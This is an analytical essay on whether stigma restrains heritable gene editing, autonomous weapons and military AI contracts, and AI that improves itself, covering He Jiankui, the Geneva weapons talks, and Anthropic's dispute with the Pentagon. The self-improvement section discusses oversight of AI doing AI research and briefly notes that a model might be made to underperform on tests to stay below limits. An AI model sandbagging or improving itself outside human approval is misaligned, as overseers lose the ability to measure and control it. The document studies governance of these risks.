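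Few couples need gene editing to avoid passing on a genetic disease. Most can use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) to create several embryos, test them and implant a healthy one. Editing would mainly help couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders that put births to such couples in the United States at fewer than a dozen a year. In sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common, there may be thousands of such couples.

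### Many national bans but no worldwide treaty

The nearest thing to a global treaty is the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, which forbids heritable changes to the genome. About 30 European countries have joined, but Britain, Germany, Russia, the United States and China have not. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) cites a 2020 survey of 96 countries in which 70 had policies against heritable editing and none allowed it.

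These policies vary greatly in force. In 2018 China relied on ministry guidelines, most of which carried no criminal penalties. In the United States, a provision that Congress adds to its annual spending bills bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any proposal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The restriction lapses if Congress fails to renew it.

In *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*, Rosemann, Balen and colleagues (2019) attribute the difficulty of making international rules to differences in values and health care needs. Governments also disagree about whether heritable editing is wrong in itself or only too dangerous for now. A similar ambiguity weakened the norm against whaling.

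### What He Jiankui did and hid

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, wanted to create children who could resist HIV by disabling CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter immune cells. Between March 2017 and November 2018 his team recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not.

The team deceived almost everyone whose permission it needed. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports that provincial investigators found the team had forged its ethics approval. According to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*, the hospital named on the approval denied reviewing the study. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so the team sent other people to take the blood tests in their place. It probably also hid what it was doing from many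 of the IVF staff. The university later said it had known nothing about the study.

The couples were also misled. Their consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine research and did not explain what stray edits might do to a child. The team washed the fathers' sperm, but nobody told the couples that this would prevent infection. They were offered treatment, care and allowances worth about $40,000, according to *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs*. He Jiankui did not tell them that he held shares in genetic testing companies.

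He was more open with a number of scientists, many of them abroad, whom later accounts call his "circle of trust". Some of them disapproved, but none alerted the public. Chen and colleagues point out that scientists normally treat such correspondence as confidential, that an informer risks being known as a troublemaker, and that there was no obvious body to tell. In this group, the fear of being seen as disloyal may have been stronger than the stigma against editing.

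On 25 November 2018, a journalist revealed the project after finding it in a Chinese clinical trial registry. The same day, He Jiankui announced on YouTube that twin girls, whom he called Lulu and Nana, had been born. Three days later, at a genome-editing summit in Hong Kong, he said that another woman was pregnant. His own data suggested that the experiment had failed. Neither twin had the deletion in CCR5 that occurs naturally in some people with resistance to HIV, and the procedure had changed their DNA elsewhere.

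The website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, at first celebrated "a historical breakthrough", but deleted the article as details emerged and condemnation spread. More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a statement denouncing the experiment, partly for damaging the reputation of Chinese science. The government suspended He Jiankui's research on 29 November, and his university dismissed him in January.

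On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. One collaborator received two years and the other a suspended sentence of 18 months, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*. All three had pleaded guilty to practising medicine without a licence. China had no specific law against implanting an edited embryo, but it soon made this a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

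He Jiankui knew the norm he was breaking. Weeks before starting, he wrote that going ahead without resolving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". But he had also received generous state funding and flattering television coverage for an earlier invention. Chen and colleagues suggest that he may have expected congratulations, and stigma can't deter someone who expects it to disappear once he succeeds. He hid the experiment from people who could stop it and planned to reveal it once it had worked, which suggests that he feared interference more than shame.

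### The 2019 call for a moratorium

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two of CRISPR's developers, called in the journal *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing. They wanted each government to pledge not to allow any pregnancy involving such editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead with a particular use if it gave public notice, spent about two years discussing the plan with other countries, and established that its society broadly agreed. Laboratory research on embryos could continue, as could gene therapy for people already born.

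The proposal relied on voluntary pledges because its supporters thought a treaty would be too slow and rigid. A government that broke its pledge would have faced embarrassment but no legal penalty.

Many prominent scientists agreed that nobody should edit babies yet but objected to a moratorium. Jennifer Doudna, another of CRISPR's inventors, preferred strict regulation because she thought an indefinite moratorium left no route to responsible use. David Baltimore, who had chaired the Hong Kong summit's organising committee, worried that a formal rule would be hard to reverse as the science improved. His committee had called He Jiankui's work irresponsible but said it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. Others doubted that one more declaration would stop someone willing to forge documents.

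This last objection is weaker than it looks, because a moratorium might have changed how the circle of trust behaved, even though it could not have stopped the forgery. It is easier to report a colleague who breaks a clear public rule than one who has only acted too early.

Governments never jointly adopted the moratorium. In 2020 an international commission convened by American and British scientific academies described the conditions under which a country might begin heritable editing. Zou and colleagues note that in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". Most of the profession therefore holds a norm of "not yet", which is much weaker than a taboo and will weaken further as the technique becomes safer.

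### Disgrace, criminal law and technical risk

A third child from He Jiankui's project was born in 2019. No other gene-edited birth is publicly known, although many laboratories have the tools to attempt one.

Criminal law explains part of this restraint in China since 2021, but it cannot explain the years before He Jiankui's announcement, when Chinese penalties were weak. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* surveyed the statements professional bodies had issued by then and found that most opposed heritable editing at the time. Only one team is known to have defied them. That is some evidence that professional norms restrained researchers, but the danger to the child was also a good reason to wait. In one 2020 study cited by Undark, nearly nine in ten cells showed signs of edits in the wrong place.

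The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov showed no sign of shame when he openly proposed in 2019 to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. He argued that parents, not scientists, should decide. He did not proceed because he never received official approval. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, as the World Health Organization had. International disapproval may therefore have influenced the ministry even though it had little effect on Rebrikov.

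Professional sanctions work through several institutions:

- *Journals.* *The CRISPR Journal* retracted an article in which He Jiankui had set out ethical principles for embryo editing and declared no competing interests. No journal has published his study of the twins.
- *Funders.* China's main public science fund will not pay for heritable editing.
- *Employers.* He Jiankui lost his university post 11 months before his conviction.
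- *Patent holders.* The Broad Institute, an American research centre that controls important CRISPR patents, prohibits human germline use in its written licences. This can restrain a company where no criminal law does, but only in countries where the patents apply.

Disgrace has affected what scientists say. In a 2026 column reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that opposes heritable editing, a columnist reported hearing from researchers who secretly favour editing embryos. The columnist wrote that most were too timid to say so publicly and were "no doubt mindful of the fate" of He Jiankui. But he went to prison as well as losing his reputation, so a researcher who fears ending up like him may fear prison or disgrace.

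Stigma also contributed to what happened after China changed its law, because the scandal prompted the legislation, much as disapproval of nuclear tests helped produce the sanctions on India. Stigma can create a legal penalty that keeps working after the shock has faded.

The public is less hostile to gene-edited babies than the profession is. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of gene editing to treat a serious disease a baby would be born with. But majorities in 16 of them also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology, which suggests that many people had no settled view. A company trying to remove the stigma might be able to persuade them.

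### Companies that say what they want to do

Several American start-ups have tried this since 2025. They announced their interest in editing embryos openly, whereas He Jiankui had worked in secret.

| Company | Stated aim and limits | Location | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Preventing severe disease; no births until research shows it is safe | San Francisco; reportedly considered the United Arab Emirates | Preclinical research |
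| Manhattan Genomics | Preventing inherited disease | New York | Closed by March 2026 |
| Bootstrap Bio | Preventing disease; also promoted genes for height and intelligence | California; considered trials on adults in Honduras | Closed in late 2025 |
| Origin Genomics | Severe inherited disease; research only | United States only | Launched in March 2026 |

Preventive has the most money and the most respectable connections. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, earned his doctorate in Doudna's laboratory and raised almost $30 million, according to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*. Its backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and the family office of Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI. A reporter told KQED that Preventive's executives had spoken privately about a couple willing to take part. Harrington denied this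 and said the company would not bring a baby to term before completing enough preclinical research.

Cathy Tie, He Jiankui's former wife, co-founded Manhattan Genomics in August 2025. She first called it the Manhattan Project, after the American atomic bomb programme. The name suggests that she saw notoriety as an advantage, which is close to counter-stigmatisation. She said she wanted to build a trillion-dollar business, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Embryo editing entrepreneur Cathy Tie closes one startup and begins another*. A prominent fertility doctor and two primate researchers still joined as contributors, so some people in the field no longer seemed to see association with embryo editing as ruinous.

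Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio both closed within about a year of attracting attention. The Center for Genetics and Society reports that they cited money and internal conflict. Stigma may have made investors harder to find, but Preventive still found some. Unlike the pension funds that shunned cluster munitions, Armstrong and Altman were investing their own fortunes and had no members or trustees to answer to.

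Tie's next company, Origin Genomics, uses much more cautious language. Its launch statement promised independent ethics oversight, compliance with federal and state rules, and not to move forward until "safety thresholds are met". Preventive makes similar promises. Both companies thus defend their work by the norm's standards and accept that editing a baby now would be wrong.

The likely market looks too small for these promises. A dozen American births a year would not repay $30 million, let alone support a trillion-dollar business. Max Berry, co-founder of the biotechnology company Nucleostream, told a 2025 conference in Berkeley that heritable editing was "only for enhancement", since embryo screening already prevents most genetic disease. He said most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Geneticists doubt that editing could raise intelligence soon, because it depends on many genes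 as well as upbringing. Demand for preventing disease could also grow. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that patients treated with gene therapy can still pass the mutation to their children.

In May 2025 an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, and two scientific societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international ban, citing safety, lack of medical need, and social and ethical risks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. Their members have a commercial reason to enforce the stigma, because they develop treatments for people already born and a scandal over edited babies could make patients and regulators wary of all gene editing. Preventive still announced its funding five months after that call.

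### The position in late 2026

None of these companies has announced a pregnancy, but the technical case for waiting is getting weaker. Base editing, a newer form of CRISPR, can change a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, which reduces the chance that the cell will repair the DNA incorrectly. After researchers edited single-cell human embryos with a newer technique, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported fears among scientists that others would rush ahead.

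The ethical argument is changing too. In November 2026 the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argued that new ways of reversing edits challenge the long-standing prohibition, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026). *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that in October Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for scientific and ethical standards backed by international oversight.

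South Africa's experience suggests that criticism can still influence a government. A section of its 2024 research guidelines was more encouraging about heritable editing than other countries' rules. The national ethics council withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected, and a public consultation began in October 2026, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). But the council gave up little, because no company was waiting to open a clinic there.

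### Few people, private benefits and a choice of country

A small team and one fertility clinic may be enough to produce a gene-edited baby, so a campaign against heritable editing has to deter almost every capable embryologist, whereas a campaign against landmines can succeed by persuading a few dozen defence ministries. The embryologists who remain willing will tend to be those who care least about their colleagues' disapproval. But He Jiankui had to deceive clinic staff to get his embryos implanted, which suggests he expected some of them to refuse. Stigma and professional rules may therefore work better on the ordinary staff a project needs than on its leader.

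The benefits also go to people with little reason to expose the practice. Parents may want privacy as well as a healthy child, and an edited baby looks like any other, so outsiders may learn of the birth only if someone involved talks. A norm that protects informers could therefore matter as much as one that condemns editing. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects that some parents would use the technique reluctantly, for fear that their child would otherwise be at a disadvantage, so even parents who disapprove of editing might pay for it.

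Moving abroad is a realistic option, as the career of the fertility doctor John Zhang shows. In 2003 he and colleagues reported a triplet pregnancy in China after moving the nucleus of one woman's fertilised egg into another's. None of the fetuses survived, and China's health ministry quickly banned the use of the technique to treat infertility, according to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*. In 2016 Zhang's New York team used a related method to help a woman avoid passing on a disease carried in her mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The team transferred the embryo in Mexico, and a boy was born.

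The FDA told Zhang in 2017 to stop marketing the procedure, but he did not go to prison or lose his career. His patient had a serious disease in her family, and Britain had already legalised this kind of treatment. He Jiankui, by contrast, had chosen a disease that doctors could prevent more safely by other means. If a company working abroad produced a healthy child whose parents had no good alternative, many people would find the company much harder to condemn.

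## Military AI and autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. The Harpy, an Israeli drone on sale since the 1990s, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. AI has widened the range of targets, because software can now recognise a vehicle or a person in video. Campaigners have been trying to stigmatise these weapons since 2013, longer than they have any other use of AI. Unlike the opponents of landmines, they began before there were many victims whose photographs they could show.

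### The campaign for human control

Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013, modeled on the campaign to ban landmines. They want a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control or that are designed to target people, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. Governments have never agreed on what "meaningful human control" requires. It could mean that a person approves every target, or only that a commander limits where and when the weapon may attack.

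The campaign against autonomous weapons has plenty of support. Thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter against them in 2015, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called them "morally repugnant". Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October 2026. The following month, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

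The United States, Russia and Israel have consistently resisted binding rules. A Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a review of new autonomous weapons by senior officials, but it does not ban any type. China said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. It then defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. One criterion was that nobody could switch the weapon off.

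### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members had earlier failed to ban landmines, but they did ban blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had come to depend on them. In November 2026 they met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. A clear majority wanted to, but any of the 128 members could block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) describes how the proposal shrank over the week. Løvold writes for Lex International, which wants a treaty.

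| Time | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" suggested in place of "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an "instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

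The members adopted roughly the last version. They can now start drafting rules, with a target of 2028, but they have not decided whether the rules will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Russia objected most and held up the agenda on the first day. Its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States argued that states should apply the existing laws of war themselves, and proposed a five-year timetable. Løvold blames both countries for weakening the text. But diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, were looking for a compromise, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks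 Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

Some of the treaty's supporters were also less committed than they had seemed. In October, France and Germany joined 48 other states in calling for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). By the end of the conference, the Guardian listed both among countries that preferred a non-binding agreement.

Russia could have let the others negotiate a protocol and then stayed out of it. Instead it fought over the word "negotiate", which suggests that it expected a rule to hurt its interests even if it didn't join, much as the United States did when it lobbied against the nuclear ban. But Russia may also have been protecting its veto, or obstructing Western-backed diplomacy, as it has often done since 2022.

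### What the objectors were fielding

The Guardian reported that Israel and the United States have used AI to help select targets for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. Software proposes these targets and a person approves them, so the weapons are not autonomous in the strict sense. A rule that only required a person to approve each strike would allow these strikes, however brief the review. The US military reportedly wants to reach 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If fifty officers shared that work, each would have about three minutes per decision. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted intelligence officers who had spent about 20 seconds on each target in Gaza. The Israeli army replied that its analysts checked every target independently.

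Armies are also building weapons that can operate without human approval. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could find and choose targets by itself. Both sides in that war have a strong reason to want such drones, because a drone that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy jams the signal.

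Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widespread. Their limited use is poor evidence of stigma, because the software still makes mistakes and no commander wants a weapon that might attack his own troops. The holdouts do use the norm's language. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed human control over autonomous weapons in the same week that American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a binding treaty. This suggests the norm affects how states justify themselves, but there is no clear case of a major military giving up an autonomous weapon that worked.

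### Google and Project Maven

Technology companies looked easier to shame than armies because they depended on engineers who could easily find other jobs. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which trained software to recognise objects in drone video. Google worked on it under a contract worth at least $9 million. Internal emails later showed that Google's managers had hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year.

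In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 Google employees, roughly one in twenty, signed a letter that began "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

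The contract was tiny for a company with $111 billion in annual revenue, but the growth Google's managers had hoped for was worth more. In October 2018 Google also dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary security certifications, so stigma was probably only part of the reason.

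Project Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data company that has always sought military work, took over much of it, and Amazon and Microsoft worked on it as subcontractors. By early 2024 American officers were using Maven's software to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. That year the army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the system, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion, more than a hundred times the known value of Google's contract. The protest changed who did the work, but there is no sign that it slowed the project for long.

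Google's restraint weakened well before it withdrew the pledge. In December 2022 it became one of four suppliers on a new Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. On 4 February 2025 it removed the pledge about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, defended the change in a blog post, arguing that democracies should lead in AI development.

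Google's employees won the pledge in 2018, but the company could cancel it at any time, and it lasted six years and eight months. During that time, Russia's invasion of Ukraine made arms work more respectable, rivals won contracts that Google might have had, and large layoffs made technology workers easier to ignore.

### OpenAI drops its ban

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words without announcing it. The Intercept, an investigative news site, noticed the change. OpenAI kept a rule against using its products to develop weapons or harm people, and said the old wording had ruled out useful work such as cybersecurity.

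In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, 17 months after it had dropped its general ban on military use. Some employees objected to the Anduril deal, but there was no protest on the scale of the 2018 one at Google. By then OpenAI's main competitors were also seeking military work, so a ban would have set it apart from the industry.

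### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, too, accepted military work. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. Its terms for them allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what happened next.

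In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to carry out lethal attacks autonomously, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. So its position on autonomous weapons was "not yet", like the scientific profession's position on gene-edited babies.

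The Pentagon replied that the government, not a supplier, decides how to fight within the law. Its spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, the dispute was more about whether a company could forbid these uses than about whether the Pentagon planned them.

The Pentagon also said it feared losing the software in the middle of an operation. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic answered that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government offered the district court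 no evidence that Anthropic could.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to label it a "supply chain risk" if it refused, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was thus treating the company as both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

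The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. In March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, one of which Congress wrote to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

The US government responded with counter-stigmatisation, which it had the power to enforce. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of "a cowardly act of corporate virtue-signaling" and promised to replace it with a "more patriotic service". This fits Link and Phelan's account of stigma as something the powerful impose, although here the government imposed it on a company for showing restraint.

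### Who took the work

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Sam Altman said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Amodei told his staff the safeguards were "safety theater". If Altman was right, part of the norm survived the change of supplier. But outsiders cannot easily check how the military uses a model on classified networks.

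Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had "never raised" such concerns. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September officials expected to finish moving all classified AI work off Claude by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

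A group of employees from Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 38 people from major AI companies warned that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. Neither effort stopped their employers from competing for the work. Google's staff had asked their own company to give up a small contract in 2018, whereas the rivals' staff in 2026 were defending a competitor even though their employers stood to gain from its loss.

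Anthropic's refusal does better than Google's on the first of the four tests, because Hegseth had told the company what the penalty would be, so it knew it was risking something valuable. But the refusal is weak evidence that stigma can restrain a holdout, since Anthropic already believed in the limits. It told the court that dropping them "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Its reputation for caution also helps it attract customers and staff, so it had commercial reasons to keep its word.

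### The price of restraint

When Google left Project Maven, it lost a contract and some future work. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company feared that the full set of government measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the agreement's maximum value. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons.

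The courts have so far disagreed about whether the government may do this. In March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic and one of the two designations. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She noted that the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Government agencies had also kept discussing how to use Mythos, then Anthropic's newest model. Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

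On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". He reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the military cannot keep using an old version forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

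Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Trade associations for government contractors told Judge Lin that their members had similar fears. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the government. Until then the designation stays in place, and any supplier considering limits of its own can see the consequences for Anthropic.

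## The 2026 campaign against AI that improves itself

The campaign against AI that improves itself began with scientists' declarations in 2024 and spread to street protests in San Francisco in 2026. In November 2026, prominent scientists, writers and technologists who had joined the campaign condemned Anthropic as reckless for using its Claude models to help build their successors. The US government had punished the same company in February for being too cautious about military AI. The campaign's supporters agree that something about self-improving AI is wrong, but they have not settled on what it is.

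Few campaigners object to every use of AI in AI research, which is already routine. The *Technical primer* published on 30 November by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes AI agents that write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Some companies use "recursive self-improvement" for any help that AI gives in improving models, and others only for AI that does the whole job by itself. A company can therefore boast of self-improvement or deny practising it, depending on which definition it uses.

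### Where to draw the line

The oldest of the current proposals dates from March 2024, when Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that an AI system should need "explicit human approval and assistance" before it copies or improves itself, and it counts building a new system of similar or greater ability as improvement. A company could meet the approval condition by having a manager sign off on each training run, even if the manager understood little of what the AI had done. The assistance condition is stricter because people must do part of the work, but the statement does not specify how much.

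Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. They asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026 but left governments to decide which ones. The organisers offered examples, including a ban on systems that replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. The Beijing line is similar but also requires human assistance. The deadline is less than a month away, and governments have not agreed on any such limit.

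Ban RSI, a protest group, wants to stop large AI companies from using any model more powerful than today's to help with AI research. Companies could still train stronger models and sell them for other work. Those models would need safeguards that made them refuse to help with AI research, even inside the company, much as models now refuse to help with hacking. Testers would try to break the safeguards. The group would allow research on monitoring and safety if it clearly did not make AI more powerful. It expects progress under this rule to continue at its present speed but not accelerate.

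Ban RSI's rule does not depend on how closely people supervise the work, so it avoids the problem of the manager who approves everything. But in its public explanation the group does not tie "today" to a date or a named model, so the line could move with every release. A safeguard would also have to distinguish ordinary programming from programming AI experiments, though a model that is good at one is also good at the other. The exemption for safety research could become a loophole. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research, and it helped turn them into commercial chatbots.

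Jackson directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, she looks at how a company sets up the work, asking how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement and which setups need stronger safeguards. For example, a model that tidies up code for an engineer to check is very different from one that can choose its own training data, start a training run and approve the result. Focusing on the setup probably comes closest to what people fear, but it is hard to turn into a slogan. Her colleagues on the institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* write that most people agree a new kind of oversight is needed, but that there is "no consensus on what that should look like".

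### What an outsider could check

People can stigmatize whoever breaks a rule only if they can tell who broke it. The table compares the proposals on this point and also includes the waiting period that Amodei suggested in November.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | AI copying or improving itself without human approval and assistance | Very little, because people give approval inside the company |
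| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Whatever governments agree on | Depends on their wording |
| Ban RSI | Using models stronger than today's for AI research | The strength and safeguards of released models, but not how a company uses its own |
| Jackson | Dangerous configurations that lack stronger safeguards | Very little without inspectors |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a new model to develop the next one for 60 to 90 days | Release dates, but not when the company first had the model |

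Ban RSI's line is the easiest to observe. Anyone can pay for access to a released model, measure its ability and try to make it do AI research. The group suggests measuring ability by the model's cost and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. It recognises that companies might make a model underperform to stay below the limit. A company also usually has its best model for some time before customers do. Outsiders cannot test the model during that period, which is when it is most useful for research.

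Satellites can photograph a data centre, and analysts can count a company's releases and job advertisements, but none of this shows whether a person or an AI chose the company's recent experiments. That evidence has to come from the companies, their employees or inspectors. California has obtained a little of it by law. Since 2026 the state has required the largest developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

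Campaigners want much more. AI Safety Connect and its co-signatories complain that the companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". OpenAI's 2025 safety framework is an example. It says that one sign a model has reached the highest level of risk is that it makes a generation of progress possible in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI promised to halt development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. The definition is fairly precise, but OpenAI holds the data and decides whether the condition has been met. AI Safety Connect wants governments to turn such company limits into a common threshold, verified by independent auditors who would choose what to test and publish what they found.

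### From superintelligence to self-improvement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published the campaign's most famous petition. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, until most scientists agreed that such AI could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. It did not mention self-improvement. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Such different people could easily agree because nobody had built a superintelligence, so they were not accusing anyone.

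On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, which later became the campaign's main target, warned in a blog post that AI systems might soon design their own successors with little human input. It said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company proposed a "global coordination mechanism" loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It gave few details beyond saying that all the leading companies would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down.

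In late July, employees of competing companies signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatures on 28 July, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, reported more than 1,200 a day later. Many signatories were senior staff, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

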